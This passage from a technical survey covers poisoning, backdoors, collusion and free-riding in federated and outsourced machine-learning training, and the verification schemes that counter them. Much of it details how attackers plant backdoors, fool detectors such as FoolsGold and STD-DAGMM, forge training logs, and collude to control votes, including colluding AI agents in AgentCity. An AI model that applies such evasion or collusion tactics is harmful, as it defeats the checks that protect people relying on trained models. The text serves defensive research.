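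The attackers had to take turns because sending all four scaled updates in the same round moved the model too far and ruined its ordinary accuracy.

In a multiple-shot attack, the attackers take part in every round without scaling their updates, which shows how easily they can plant the backdoor. The distributed attack did better than the lone attacker on all four data sets and against FoolsGold, a defence that gives less weight to clients whose updates resemble one another over time. By round 30 on the digits, the distributed attack succeeded 91.55% of the time and the lone attacker 2.91%.

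### More attackers or a split trigger?

The weights suggest that the FoolsGold result reflects the number of malicious updates rather than stealth. FoolsGold gave the lone attacker, who supplied one update per round, a weight of 1.00, so it had not detected that attack. The four distributed attackers supplied four of the ten updates in every round and had a combined weight of 3.98.

Xie, Huang and colleagues matched the total number of altered pixels, but not the number of attackers. In an appendix, they let the lone attacker send four updates, each trained with a quarter as many poisoned examples per batch. The distributed attack then did better on the digits and on loan records, but worse on CIFAR-10 and another set of photographs. They did not consider this comparison completely fair either, because one client attacked four times.

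*SoK* (Lian, Zeng and Wang, 2026) added the missing comparison, in which the same attackers all use the complete trigger. In 875 training runs, adding attackers raised the success rate in every configuration, by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average. Splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by −16.5 to +18.5 points when both versions were equally well tuned.

They also repeated the single-shot attack on CIFAR-10. After 100 honest rounds, the split trigger's success rate was 8.5 points higher than that of a lone attacker who had sent one update, in line with the original finding. But four attackers using the complete trigger had a success rate 22.8 points higher than the lone attacker's, and a single attacker who sent four updates came within 6.1 points of those four. Most of the reported advantage therefore comes from sending more false updates.

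Splitting the trigger changed what the model learned. In models trained on separate bars, the best single bar was typically 86% as effective as the complete trigger, compared with 19% in models trained on the complete trigger. A defence could therefore suppress the complete trigger but leave a part of it that still works. Lian and colleagues did not see this in the repairs they tried, but none of the 15 earlier papers they checked had tested for it.

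The position of the bars mattered too. On CIFAR-10, after 100 honest rounds, the split trigger ended 9.6 points below the complete one when the bars were close together, as in the original attack, and 16.6 points above it when one bar was in each corner of the image. Xie, Huang and colleagues had found that bars in the corners worked badly, but they used scaled single-shot updates, while the newer test used unscaled updates over 200 rounds.

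Lian and colleagues' newer experiments do not support the claim that splitting the trigger helps attackers get past defences. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum, FLAME and FLTrust all accepted a smaller share of split-trigger updates than of complete-trigger ones. Success rates were 3.0% to 8.8% with the split trigger and 9.4% to 27.7% with the complete one. However, the experiments did not include RFA or FoolsGold, the two defences in the original paper's main comparison.

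*DBA-DFL* (2025) found that without a central server, the attack's success also depended on where the attackers sat in the network, and proposed that they map the network before attacking.

### False agreement on duplicated work

A requester who holds the data can give the same task to several performers and accept the majority answer. Honest answers have to match exactly or within a tolerance for rounding.

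Independent random errors rarely match. Suppose each performer makes an error 1% of the time, and each error produces one of a million equally likely wrong values. Two performers then return the same wrong value with probability 0.01 × 0.01 / 1,000,000, or one in ten billion. They are even less likely to return the same wrong gradient by accident, unless their errors have a common cause such as a software bug. Colluders can always return the same wrong gradient, because one of them can send it to the others.

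If 20% of performers collude and the requester picks three at random, the chance that at least two are colluders is

3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

or 10.4%. If the requester instead uses two copies and accepts only matching answers, both performers must be colluders, which happens 4% of the time. The table gives the chance that colluders control the accepted answer.

| Share of colluders | Majority of three | Majority of five | Two must match | Three must match |
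|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10.4% | 5.8% | 4.0% | 0.8% |
| 40% | 35.2% | 31.7% | 16.0% | 6.4% |
| 60% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 36.0% | 21.6% |

Once colluders are more than half of the performers, a larger vote helps them.

Requiring two copies to match makes it harder for colluders to get a false answer accepted, but lets a single colluder block an answer. With 20% colluders who always lie, two copies disagree 32% of the time. *Supervised Distributed Computing* describes a common solution, which is to ask a third performer, and more if necessary, until a majority agrees. This worked against isolated cheats in SETI@home, a volunteer computing project, but it doesn't work well against a large group of colluders. The third performer is also a colluder 20% of the time, so the chance of accepting a false answer is 4% + 32% × 20% = 10.4%, the same as with three copies from the start. The requester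 only saves work, using an average of 2.32 copies per task instead of three.

Colluders who can tell they have the same task can avoid exposure by cheating only when they control the vote. *AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, models three agents carrying out the same task. If each honest agent has a 50% chance of detecting a problem, the system detects it 87.5% of the time with no colluders, 75% with one, and never with two.

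### Assigning the copies

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) applies majority voting to training. Its simplest scheme divides performers into groups of 2s + 1, where s is the number of attackers to guard against. Everyone in a group computes the same gradients, and the server takes the majority answer. Even if all s attackers are in one group, the s + 1 honest performers outvote them. The final model is therefore identical to one trained without attackers, which is a stronger guarantee than robust aggregation offers. The paper also proves that no scheme can guarantee this with fewer than 2s + 1 copies of each gradient, so protecting against ten attackers takes 21 copies.

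In *DETOX*, Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) reduced this overhead by accepting that attackers will win some votes. The server puts performers into small random groups, takes a majority vote in each, and combines the winning answers with a robust rule. When attackers are a small enough share of performers, the expected number of votes they win falls exponentially as groups get larger.

For example, 99 performers, including 20 attackers, would form 33 groups of three. If the groups were assigned at random, the attackers would control about three votes. If the attackers could choose their places, they could put two attackers in each of ten groups and control ten votes.

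*ByzShield* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2020) criticises this dependence on chance and notes that the guarantees in *DETOX* hold only when fewer than one performer in 40 is an attacker. *ByzShield* instead assumes that attackers know every assignment and can choose which performers to corrupt. It gives each performer several tasks and limits how many tasks any two performers share.

One version uses Latin squares, grids in which each symbol appears once in every row and column. With three suitable 5 × 5 squares, a server can spread 25 tasks over 15 performers so that each task has three copies and any two performers share at most one task. Two attackers can then control at most one of the 25 tasks, whereas with five fixed groups of three, two attackers in the same group would control five.

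In simulations, the share of corrupted gradients was 36% lower on average than with earlier methods. The system still needs a limit on the number of attackers, because enough of them would hold a majority on every task.

### What a coalition can always achieve

Attacks that split a trigger or fake agreement exploit particular systems. Mahloujifar, Mahmoody and Mohammed (2019) proved in *Universal Multi-Party Poisoning Attacks* that colluders have some power over any learning system that combines data or updates from several parties, whatever defence it uses.

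Take any bad outcome, such as the finished model rejecting one particular loan application. Suppose it has probability μ without an attack. If colluders control k of the m parties, they can raise that probability to about

μ^(1 − p·k/m)

Here p limits how far the corrupted parties can depart from their normal data. With p = 1 they can send anything, and with p = 0.1 at least 90% of what they send is honest. If μ is 1% and p is 1, controlling a fifth of the parties raises the probability to 2.5%, and controlling half raises it to 10%.

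The attack works with correctly labeled data. Whenever a corrupted party has to send data, the attacker draws a plausible example and simulates the rest of the training. If the simulation ends in the bad outcome, the attacker sends that example. Otherwise, it draws another and repeats the simulation. Each example looks normal, but selecting them this way makes the bad outcome more likely.

The attack would be very hard to carry out in practice. The attacker must be able to draw realistic samples of every party's data, and if the bad outcome has a 1% chance, the attacker needs about 100 simulated training runs to choose the first message. The attack also can't produce an outcome that would never happen by chance. The theorem gives a minimum for what colluders can achieve, and attacks designed for a particular system can do much more.

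### What limits collusion

Random assignment keeps colluders from choosing to work on the same task, provided they can't predict or influence the draw. *VeriLLM* (2025), a system for checking the output of language models, publishes each draw with a proof that lets anyone verify it. Performers must also publish a cryptographic fingerprint of their results before they learn which parts the system will inspect, so they can't adjust their answers afterwards.

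When performers can check an answer without repeating the whole task, random assignment needs to pick only one honest performer, rather than an honest majority. Even if 60% of performers are colluders, ten random picks will all be colluders only 0.6% of the time. *Supervised Distributed Computing* has each new performer check earlier answers before doing any work. If one is correct, the performer passes it on, so on average little more than one honest performer carries out each task. The difficulty is finding a check that takes little computation. Such checks exist for matrix multiplication and sorting, but the system assumes that one is available for other tasks.

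A deposit deters cheating if the expected penalty exceeds the gain. If cheating saves a performer $1 and the requester detects it 5% of the time, the deposit must be more than $20. But comparing the results from copies of a task never exposes colluders who cheat only when they hold every copy, so without another check, no deposit is large enough to deter them. Auditors can expose them, unless the auditors are also colluding. *A Compute Center Anyone Can Join* (2026), which uses workers' earnings as collateral, assumes that auditors and workers do not collude, and suggests having several independent auditors check one another.

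A trusted referee can settle a disputed task without a vote by recomputing it. *Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Computation via Task Replication and Local Computations* (Rajesh, Karamchandani and Prabhakaran, 2025) calculates how many copies of each task this saves. With at most s colluders, a task needs at least s + 1 copies to guarantee one honest answer, and 2s + 1 to make a majority vote safe. Between these limits, the requester can use s + u copies, so that at least u honest performers return the correct answer. It rejects any answer returned by fewer than u performers and sends the remaining disputes to the referee. Each ruling exposes at least u liars, so the referee rules at most s/u times.

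With four colluders, for instance, the requester could use six copies instead of nine and would need at most two rulings, however many tasks there were. Each ruling still requires repeating a whole task, although Verde, a referee procedure for machine-learning jobs, narrows a dispute to a small part of the task.

### One owner with many identities

Most of these limits are expressed as numbers of accounts, but the danger depends on who controls those accounts. Suppose a network has 80 honest performers and one owner with 20 accounts. The owner would hold a majority in 10.4% of three-copy votes. If the owner opened another 100 accounts, it would have 60% of all accounts and a majority in 64.8% of the votes. It wouldn't need 120 computers, because it could compute one answer and submit it from several accounts. Even if that answer were correct, the requester would have paid for checks that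 were never done.

Majority voting fails when one owner can easily create many accounts. Random assignment still prevents the owner from choosing its tasks, but an owner with more accounts is likely to receive more of them. Careful assignment of overlapping tasks also fails, because it depends on a limit on the number of attackers.

FoolsGold tries to solve the problem by looking for accounts that behave alike, without checking identities. It doesn't assume a limit on the number of attackers, but they can evade it by making their updates different from one another, as in the distributed backdoor attack on the digits.

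Deposits work better if every account has to pay one, because an attacker with 120 accounts must then pay 120 deposits. They still do not deter undetected cheating. Collateral made up of past earnings is weaker, because a new account has no earnings to lose.

A referee's ruling doesn't depend on how many accounts support an answer, but someone has to dispute the answer first. An owner whose accounts hold every copy of a task can therefore avoid a ruling by never disputing the answer, unless the referee also checks undisputed tasks. The limit of s/u rulings also fails if exposed liars can return under new names, because each return can force another ruling.

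Identity checks make it harder for one owner to pose as many. They can't stop separate owners from agreeing to cheat together, or an owner from paying other people to register.

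## Free-riders who return the model they were sent

In federated learning, every client receives the shared model, which is often its only reward for training on its own data. A free-rider collects this reward without doing the training. (Other free-riders copy updates for payment, or sell a cheap model's answers as those of a better one.)

A client may free-ride because it has no suitable data or is unwilling to use it, or because it wants to save computing power (Lin, Du and Liu, *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, 2019). *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) distinguishes anonymous free-riders, which lack data or computing power, from selfish ones, which have both but withhold them. A selfish free-rider is harder to catch because it can train honestly whenever that helps it avoid suspicion.

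### Faking an update

The simplest way to free-ride is to return the model unchanged. *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi, 2020) calls this plain free-riding. The server can detect it by subtracting the model it sent from the one it received. The other methods disguise the fact that the free-rider did no training.

Suppose the last round of the delivery example moved w from 2 to 2.4. Honest clients would now return changes that average 0.32. The table shows what a free-rider might send instead.

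| Method | Change sent | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 0 | Every parameter's change is exactly zero. |
| Random weights | A random number between −R and R | The update points in no useful direction. |
| Delta weights | 0.4, the shared model's last change | Several free-riders would send identical updates. |
| Delta weights plus noise | 0.4 plus a small random number | The noise must match the spread of honest updates. |
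| Unchanged model plus noise | A small random number | The noise must shrink as honest updates do. |

Lin and colleagues proposed the random and delta methods. Delta weights are convincing because the model usually changes similarly from one round to the next, and the last change already contains the honest clients' work. Fraboni and colleagues proposed adding noise to the unchanged model. Their free-rider matches the initial noise to how far the parameters moved in the first round, then reduces it over time.

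### How much free-riders slow training

Suppose ten clients have equal weight and two return the model unchanged. If G is the current model and H is the average of the eight honest clients' models, the server computes

G_new = (8·H + 2·G) / 10 = G + 0.8 · (H − G)

The eight honest clients alone would have moved the model by H − G. With the free-riders, it moves in the same direction but only 80% as far.

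In the delivery example, honest clients remove 20% of the remaining error in each round. If two of the ten clients are free-riders, this falls to 16%. The next table shows how many rounds it takes to remove 99% of the initial error.

| Share of free-riders | Error removed per round | Rounds needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 21 |
| 20% | 16% | 27 |
| 50% | 10% | 44 |
| 90% | 2% | 228 |

Delta weights slow training less than returning the model unchanged. If the two free-riders send the global model's last change, each step is 0.8 times the honest change plus 0.2 times the previous step, which is the formula for momentum with β = 0.2. As long as the honest clients' changes keep pointing in the same direction, the steps soon return to almost full length.

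These calculations assume plain averaging, and a robust rule can do worse. Late in training, when honest updates are mostly noise, Krum favours updates near the centre of the honest ones, as it does in the attack from *A Little Is Enough*. With eight honest clients, two unchanged models and f = 2, Krum would pick an unchanged model. The global model would then stay the same, and the next round could easily end the same way.

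### When training still reaches the honest model

Fraboni and colleagues proved that under plain averaging, the expected difference between a model trained with free-riders and one trained by the honest clients alone goes to zero over many rounds. Returning the model unchanged slows training but doesn't pull the average towards any particular point, so the honest updates still balance at the same point.

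The proof makes several assumptions:

- At least one client is honest, and training without free-riders converges on average.
- Each honest client's loss has the shape of a simple bowl around that client's own best model.
- The noise in honest training follows a normal distribution, and its size doesn't depend on the presence of free-riders.

Individual runs still differ by chance, as two honest runs would. A free-rider who adds noise increases the variance of the final difference by

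p²φ² / (1 − (ε + p)²)

Here p is the free-rider's share of all the examples that clients report having, and φ is the standard deviation of its noise. ε is the honest clients' share multiplied by the fraction of their starting error that remains after local training, so it is zero if they train all the way to their own best models. In that case, with p = 0.1, the extra variance is about 0.01φ², and the free-rider's noise typically shifts the final parameter by about a tenth of φ. If the free-rider's noise and the honest clients' noise both fade to zero, so does the difference.

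The experiments are an important check because neural networks don't have simple bowl-shaped losses. Five honest clients trained with one, five or 45 free-riders to classify handwritten digits, classify CIFAR-10 images, or predict the next character in Shakespeare. On Shakespeare, the final accuracy was similar in every case and within the range of 30 honest runs. With five free-riders, the loss fell slightly more slowly. With 45, it was still far from its minimum when training stopped. This delay didn't show in the final accuracy because honest training got close to its final accuracy early.

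The comparison is always with the honest clients alone, so it leaves out what the model would have gained if the free-riders had contributed data. If a selfish free-rider has the only records of a rare disease, the model won't learn from those records, however long training continues.

### How free-riding differs from poisoning

Unlike a poisoner, a free-rider wants the model to turn out well. In *Dynamic Free-Rider Detection in Cross-Silo Federated Learning via Simulated Attack Patterns*, Nakamura (2026) therefore assumes that free-riders are a minority, since a majority would spoil the model they hope to receive. Free-riders mostly cause delay and extra cost for honest clients, who must also, unfairly, share a valuable model with someone who did nothing.

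A poisoner can plant a backdoor in one round, but a free-rider must cheat in most rounds to save much work, which gives the server many chances to notice. In a 50-round job, skipping one round saves only 2% of the work, and skipping all but the first two saves 96%.

Lin and colleagues assume that free-riders cheat in every round, because a client without data can never train properly. Nakamura studies dynamic free-riders, who train honestly at first and start cheating later, perhaps because their budget or priorities change.

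### Detecting fake updates

Lin and colleagues tested detection with 100 clients training a small network on handwritten digits. They first used an autoencoder, a network that compresses and then reconstructs each update, expecting unusual updates to be harder to reconstruct. But a free-rider's random update was the easiest to reconstruct when its values were very small. An existing method called DAGMM, which also models how the compressed updates are distributed, detected the random updates but not delta weights with added noise.

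Their own method, STD-DAGMM, also uses the standard deviation of the values in each update. It clearly separated a lone free-rider from honest clients under every faking method they tried. But when 20 free-riders used delta weights plus noise, no threshold completely separated the two groups.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack*, look at the process of training instead of only its result. Each client counts how often each parameter in the second-to-last layer changes by more than the average amount during local training, and sends the counts to the server. A free-rider does no local training, so it has to invent its counts. The server adds up each client's counts over all rounds and compares the clients.

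Nakamura showed that this running total helps free-riders avoid detection if they begin honestly. In tests on handwritten digits, detection often failed when 30% of clients began free-riding after two honest rounds. Against delta weights, the average F1 score was about 0.2. F1 combines the share of flagged clients who are free-riders with the share of free-riders who are flagged, and equals 1 when both shares are 100%. Using only the current round's counts improved detection of several other free-riding methods, but not of delta weights.

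The server also knows how the shared model last changed, and Nakamura's own method, S2-WEF, uses this. Each round, it calculates the counts that a client using delta weights would submit and looks for clients with similar counts. It also compares the clients with one another to catch other kinds of fake update.

The main tests had ten clients, one of which stopped training after two rounds. They covered four datasets, each divided evenly and unevenly, and five faking methods. S2-WEF averaged an F1 of at least 0.90 in 39 of the 40 combinations and 0.86 in the other. On unevenly divided CIFAR-10 data with delta weights, it scored 0.98, compared with 0.58 for STD-DAGMM and zero for the method of Chen, Li and colleagues without the running total. The comparison may be unfair to STD-DAGMM, which must first learn from honest updates, because Nakamura redistributed the data between that training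 and the test.

One of the five faking methods was new and divided the last change into many small, noisy steps to produce realistic counts. S2-WEF still scored at least 0.91 against it. But a client that trains honestly at first could record its real counts and imitate them later. Nakamura leaves this problem open but suggests that the server could choose the layer at random, so the client would have to imitate many layers.

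### Asking for evidence of training

A server can also give clients specific examples to learn and check whether they learned them. *FRIDA* (Recasens, Horváth and colleagues, 2024) adds 100 such examples, called canaries, to each client's training in every round. The server then applies techniques that attackers normally use to find out whether a model was trained on someone's private data. One test measures the returned model's loss on the canaries. Another checks whether the update points in the direction that training on the canaries would produce.

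In tests on 100 clients with similar data, the direction test scored between 0.90 and 0.97 with 10, 20 or 40 free-riders. STD-DAGMM scored at most 0.05 with 40 free-riders. The direction test evaluates each client separately, so it doesn't depend on free-riders being rare.

But a selfish free-rider can train only on the canaries. In the experiments with eight clients, each client had 4,000 examples of its own, and three passes over the canaries would take only about 7% of the full work. Such a free-rider passed the direction test, but the loss test still distinguished it from honest clients.

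Two further tests in *FRIDA* need no canaries and instead estimate from each update which categories the client's data contain. One compares these estimates between rounds, and the other checks for estimates that only combine the shared model's overall category mix with a uniform one.

*Robust Client-Server Watermarking for Split Federated Learning* (2025) uses a harmless backdoor as evidence that a client has trained. Each client trains its part of the model to respond to a secret trigger, then reveals the trigger so the server can test it. In an experiment with three honest clients and two free-riders, the trigger worked almost 0% of the time for the free-rider who reused the previous round's model and 18.5% of the time for the one who forged a trigger. A client could presumably pass this test too by training only on its trigger.

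All these checks require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation hides. Clients can instead protect their data by adding noise to their updates, but that weakens the canary tests. Recasens and colleagues found that neither canary test scored above 0.25 when honest clients added noise. The test for mixed estimates still scored at least 0.88 against two of the three faking methods.

### Reputation schemes

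Reputation schemes combine evidence from many rounds and can adjust the reward accordingly. In *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* (Xu and Lyu, 2021), the server updates each client's reputation r with the formula

r_new = 0.95 · r_old + 0.05 · cos(A, Δ)

Here Δ is the client's update, A is the combined update, and cos measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 meaning the same direction and about 0 meaning unrelated directions. The server gives more weight to clients with better reputations and sends them more of the combined update. It permanently removes any client whose reputation falls below a third of an equal share.

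Xu and Lyu tested this on handwritten digits with ten honest clients and two free-riders who sent random numbers. The server removed both free-riders within five rounds. The honest clients' models reached 91% to 94% accuracy, compared with 97% under plain averaging with no defence, which suggests that the scheme's main benefit here was denying free-riders the model. Accuracy was 57% to 64% with Multi-Krum and 1% with the median. Guessing would be expected to give 10%, so the median part of the experiment may have been faulty.

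Random numbers are an easy test for the reputation scheme because they rarely agree with the combined update. Delta weights usually agree with it because they repeat the previous combined update, so a free-rider who sends them could earn a better reputation than an honest client with noisy data. Nakamura cites earlier work that found the scheme ineffective against delta weights.

The method of Chen, Li and colleagues builds separate models for suspected free-riders and everyone else, so that suspected free-riders don't receive the model the others trained. S2-WEF leaves suspicious updates out of the average but still sends every client the same model, so even a detected free-rider receives the trained model.

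Paying clients according to their contribution would require a reliable way to measure it. In *Decentral and Incentivized Federated Learning Frameworks*, Witt, Heyer and colleagues (2022) reviewed 40 designs that combine rewards with a blockchain, a shared record that no single party controls. They found none ready for production and noted that an update doesn't directly show how much it improves the model.

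### Honest clients who look like free-riders

An honest client can return the model unchanged. In the delivery example, the performer with the four-day delivery calculates a gradient of 2(4 − 4) = 0 once w reaches 4. A gradient of exactly zero is very unlikely in a large network, but a client with little or unusual data may still return an update that looks fake.

*Data-Free Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning using Gradient von Neumann Entropy* (2026) tests a free-rider that has very little data and duplicates it until its dataset looks as large as everyone else's. This client does train, so it could also count as a small contributor that overstates how much data it has. In experiments with five clients, the paper's method identified the free-rider well in the middle and later stages of training. Early on, the method missed more free-riders and sometimes flagged honest clients.

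Differences between clients' data also make ordinary free-riders harder to find. When Recasens and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 very unevenly among eight clients, one of them a free-rider, the F1 of the canary loss test fell from 0.94 to 0.30. The F1 of the test for mixed estimates fell from 0.84 to 0.66, but remained perfect on a similar dataset with 100 categories. Nakamura tested S2-WEF on less uneven data, so its high scores don't show that it would do better under these conditions.

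S2-WEF also raises false alarms. In tests without free-riders, it wrongly flagged 8.8% of clients per round on income data and 9.7% on CIFAR-10. Leaving out their updates lowered the model's accuracy by less than half a percentage point, but expelling clients after a single flag would do much more harm.

Waiting for repeated flags helps if false alarms are random, because over 20 rounds an honest client would receive about two flags and a free-rider close to 20. Like averaging over rounds, it doesn't help when false alarms come from lasting differences between clients' data. In one of Nakamura's runs on income data, an honest client's counts resembled the simulated fake so closely that the run's score dropped sharply.

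Lyu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *How to Democratise and Protect AI*, acknowledge that an honest participant with limited or very different data may get a low rating, but consider it reasonable for the others to isolate that participant. Isolation may suit a group whose members all want a model for similar data. It is harder to justify for hospitals, because a hospital with unusual patients may have data that the others lack.

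Organisations currently rely on contracts to deal with free-riding. Everyone interviewed for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice* (2025) said that their projects involved established relationships and legal agreements, which cover the training procedure, the expected data and penalties for violations. Some interviewees reported concerns that clients with less data benefit unfairly. A contract can settle that dispute by stating how much data each client must provide, but clients still have to trust one another to train on that data.

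## Spot checks on outsourced training

A requester who gives a whole training job to one performer has no other updates to compare with the result, but usually has the training data and can use it to check the work. Repeating the whole job would defeat the purpose of outsourcing it, so the requester needs a way to check only part of the work.

*VeriML* (Zhao, Shen and colleagues, 2019) describes a provider that charges for 10,000 training steps but carries out only 1,000. The requester receives a model of the right shape but can't tell from it how many steps the provider ran. VeriML checks a small random sample of steps. With a single provider, each training step is a round.

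### Committing before the check

A simple sample is easy to cheat. If the requester names the rounds in advance, the performer can compute only those. If the requester asks for round 700 afterwards, the performer can run one step from an invented starting model and present it as round 700. *VeriML* prevents this by making the performer commit to every round before the requester chooses which ones to check:

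1. The requester sends the data and a random seed that determines which examples belong to each round.
2. The performer trains the model. After each round it calculates a short identifier from the parameters, and from time to time it saves a full copy.
3. The performer sends all the identifiers, which it can no longer change.
4. The requester picks some rounds at random.
5. For each of these, the performer restores the model from a saved copy. It then produces a cryptographic proof that one training step on the agreed examples leads from the previous identifier to the next.
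6. If every proof passes, the requester pays through a blockchain contract, which releases the money once the performer publishes the key to the encrypted model.

The proofs don't reveal the parameters, so the requester can't obtain the model from the checks and then refuse to pay.

The identifiers don't guarantee that each round starts with the model that the previous round produced. To reduce the computation needed for the proofs, *VeriML* hashes (computes a short fingerprint of) a weighted sum of the model's parameters instead of the whole model. The performer must know the coefficients to calculate this sum, and can therefore look for another model with the same sum. With coefficients of 2 and 3, for example, the parameters (4, 1) and (1, 3) both give 11. A saboteur could end one round with the first pair and start the next with the second, and the proofs for both rounds would pass. The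 paper's security argument doesn't account for this because it treats the coefficients as unpredictable. Hashing every parameter would fix the problem but require more computation.

### The chance of catching a false round

Suppose the requester checks each round with probability q, and a check always exposes a false round. One false round escapes with probability 1 − q, and k false rounds all escape with probability (1 − q)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore

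1 − (1 − q)^k

| False rounds | 1% of rounds checked | 10% checked | 50% checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 5 | 5% | 41% | 97% |
| 20 | 18% | 88% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

*VeriML* checks a fixed number of rounds instead of a fixed share. If a performer skips 30% of 100,000 rounds, a randomly chosen round has a 70% chance of being genuine. The chance of missing every skipped round is about 3% with ten checks (0.7¹⁰) and 0.7% with 14. Zhao and colleagues conclude that 10 to 15 checks are enough for a job of almost any length, because a performer has to skip many rounds to make cheating worthwhile.

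But 14 checks would find a single false round among 100,000 only 0.014% of the time. Xing and colleagues warn about this weakness of sampling.

A saboteur may need only one false round, because a performer who trains the model alone can replace all of it with a backdoored copy in one step. The best time to do this is near the end, when little honest training remains to erase the backdoor. A requester who always checks the last few hundred rounds would force the saboteur to act earlier.

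### How large a penalty has to be

As with the deposits that deter colluders, the expected penalty has to exceed the gain. If skipping a round saves the performer an amount s and being caught costs it P, skipping one round is unprofitable if

P > s / q

A performer who skips k rounds saves k·s but pays the penalty only once, so the condition becomes

P > k·s / (1 − (1 − q)^k)

If the requester checks 10% of rounds, the penalty needed to deter a trainer from skipping 20 rounds must exceed about 23 times what the trainer saves by skipping one. For 1,000 skipped rounds, the penalty must exceed about 1,000 times that saving, which equals the cost of all the skipped work.

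Withholding the fee can be enough to deter cheating. Suppose a job has 1,000 rounds that cost the performer $1 each, and the fee is $1,200. An honest performer makes $200. A performer who skips 300 rounds spends only $700, but if the requester checks one random round and pays nothing if that round was skipped, the performer gets paid 70% of the time. Its expected profit is 0.7 × $1,200 − $700 = $140, which is less than the honest performer's $200. With ten checks, it would lose $666 on average.

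This calculation covers the kind of performer that Zhao and colleagues assume, one that is "malicious but rational" and cheats only for economic gain. A free-rider can gain at most the cost of the job. A saboteur's gain has no such limit. If a backdoor is worth B to the saboteur and the requester discards any model that fails a check, one false round is unprofitable only if

P > B · (1 − q) / q

At a checking rate of 10%, the penalty must be more than nine times the value of the backdoor to deter an attacker. If the backdoor is worth $1 million to the attacker, the penalty must be more than $9 million, for a job that may cost $1,200.

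Someone must also decide when a penalty is due. Zhao and colleagues point out that when a requester reports a failed check, a blockchain contract can't easily determine whether the performer cheated or the requester is lying. *PoGO* (Orlicki, 2025), a blockchain design for training models, leaves the decision to other participants. A performer loses part of its deposit unless participants holding at least two thirds of all deposits approve its update.

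Their checks are fairly weak. They test whether the model's loss on a small sample of data has fallen, and whether one random piece of the full model matches a compressed copy that the performer published earlier. Orlicki concedes that checking a single piece is unlikely to expose a sophisticated forgery. A model the size of GPT-3 would have about 70,000 pieces of 10 megabytes each, so the check would usually miss a change to one piece. A backdoored model that had also improved on ordinary text would pass the loss test.

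### Repeating recorded steps

If the requester may see the parameters, it can repeat a round itself instead of asking for a cryptographic proof. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues developed this idea in *Proof-of-Learning* (2021). The performer keeps a log of intermediate models, the data used between them, signatures of that data, and the training settings. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the condition that every recorded step must meet:

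d(θᵢ₊₁, g(θᵢ, xᵢ)) ≤ ε

Here g(θᵢ, xᵢ) is the model the verifier gets by training the recorded model θᵢ on the recorded data xᵢ. The function d measures how far this model is from the next recorded one, and ε is the tolerance for rounding differences between machines.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) explains that verifiers save work by repeating only the training segments where the parameters changed most, since honest steps tend to be small. A saboteur who knows this can spread its changes over many ordinary-looking segments. *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that attackers could forge the training logs used in these checks.

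### Finding the first wrong operation

*Verde* can catch a single false round with certainty if at least one honest performer does the same job. The requester hires two or more performers and compares their final models. If the models differ, a referee settles the disagreement by finding the first point at which the performers' computations differ, so *Verde* does not need the honest majority that voting on duplicated work requires. The requester can be the referee, even if it has little computing power.

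Suppose two performers disagree after 8,000 training steps. During training, each saved a checkpoint every 400 steps. The referee first looks for the step where they diverged:

1. Both performers send hashes of their checkpoints. The referee finds the last pair that match and the first pair that don't, which narrows the dispute to 400 steps.
2. Both repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20th step.
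3. Both repeat the disputed 20 steps and send a hash for each one, which leaves a single step.

Each performer has repeated 420 steps, about 5% of the job. The referee could now repeat the disputed step, but a step on a large model may need more memory than it has. It therefore divides the step into operations, such as individual matrix multiplications. For each operation, both performers send a hash that covers its type, inputs and outputs. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ and decides who is right:

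- If they disagree about which operation comes next, the referee consults the model's specification.
- If they disagree about an input, the referee traces it to the checkpoint or earlier operation that it came from, on which both have already agreed.
- If only the outputs differ, the referee repeats that one operation.

Each checkpoint's hash is computed from the hashes of all the operations in the latest step, so a performer can't report operations that are inconsistent with the checkpoint's hash. Arun and colleagues estimate that the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model.

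Since the referee treats any difference as an error, honest performers must produce identical bits even on different GPUs. *Verde* includes software that ensures this by fixing the order of additions in every sum. With this software, training a Llama model with 1 billion parameters took 67% longer on an A100 GPU and 374% longer on a smaller T4. Two performers with A100s would therefore need about 3.3 times the computation of one ordinary run. The software works only with 32-bit numbers and one GPU per performer, whereas large training runs use many GPUs and often lower precision.

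Srivastava and colleagues instead have the performer compute in higher precision, round the results, and record borderline rounding decisions so that an auditor can repeat them. According to Arun and colleagues, training the language model GPT-2 this way takes only 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, but produces 18 megabytes of records per step.

*Verde* offers no protection if every performer is dishonest, so Arun and colleagues want a large pool of performers who are unlikely to collude or to share a faulty data centre.

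A requester could reduce the cost by hiring a second performer to repeat only one job in ten, or it could spend the same amount repeating a random tenth of the rounds in every job. Both methods catch a single false round 10% of the time. If a job contains 20 false rounds, repeating whole jobs still catches the cheating only 10% of the time, while repeating some rounds of every job catches it 88% of the time.

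### Random audits with bans

When many performers train one model, they can audit one another. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov et al., 2022) combines random audits with centered clipping, which limits the damage from a false gradient until an audit exposes the attacker.

All the performers have the same public data, and a public seed determines which examples each one uses. In every round, they publish hashes of their gradients before exchanging the gradients themselves. They then jointly generate a random number, which no participant can predict or control, to choose one or more validators. Each validator recomputes another performer's gradient instead of calculating its own for the next round.

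If a validator reports an error, all the other performers repeat the calculation. They permanently ban the accused if the gradient was wrong, or the accuser if it was correct, which deters false accusations. Malicious validators can still protect their partners by not reporting their errors.

In the main experiments, 7 of 16 performers were malicious, and malicious validators never reported anyone. With one validator per round, a given attacker faces an honest validator with probability

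9/16 × 1/15 = 3.75%

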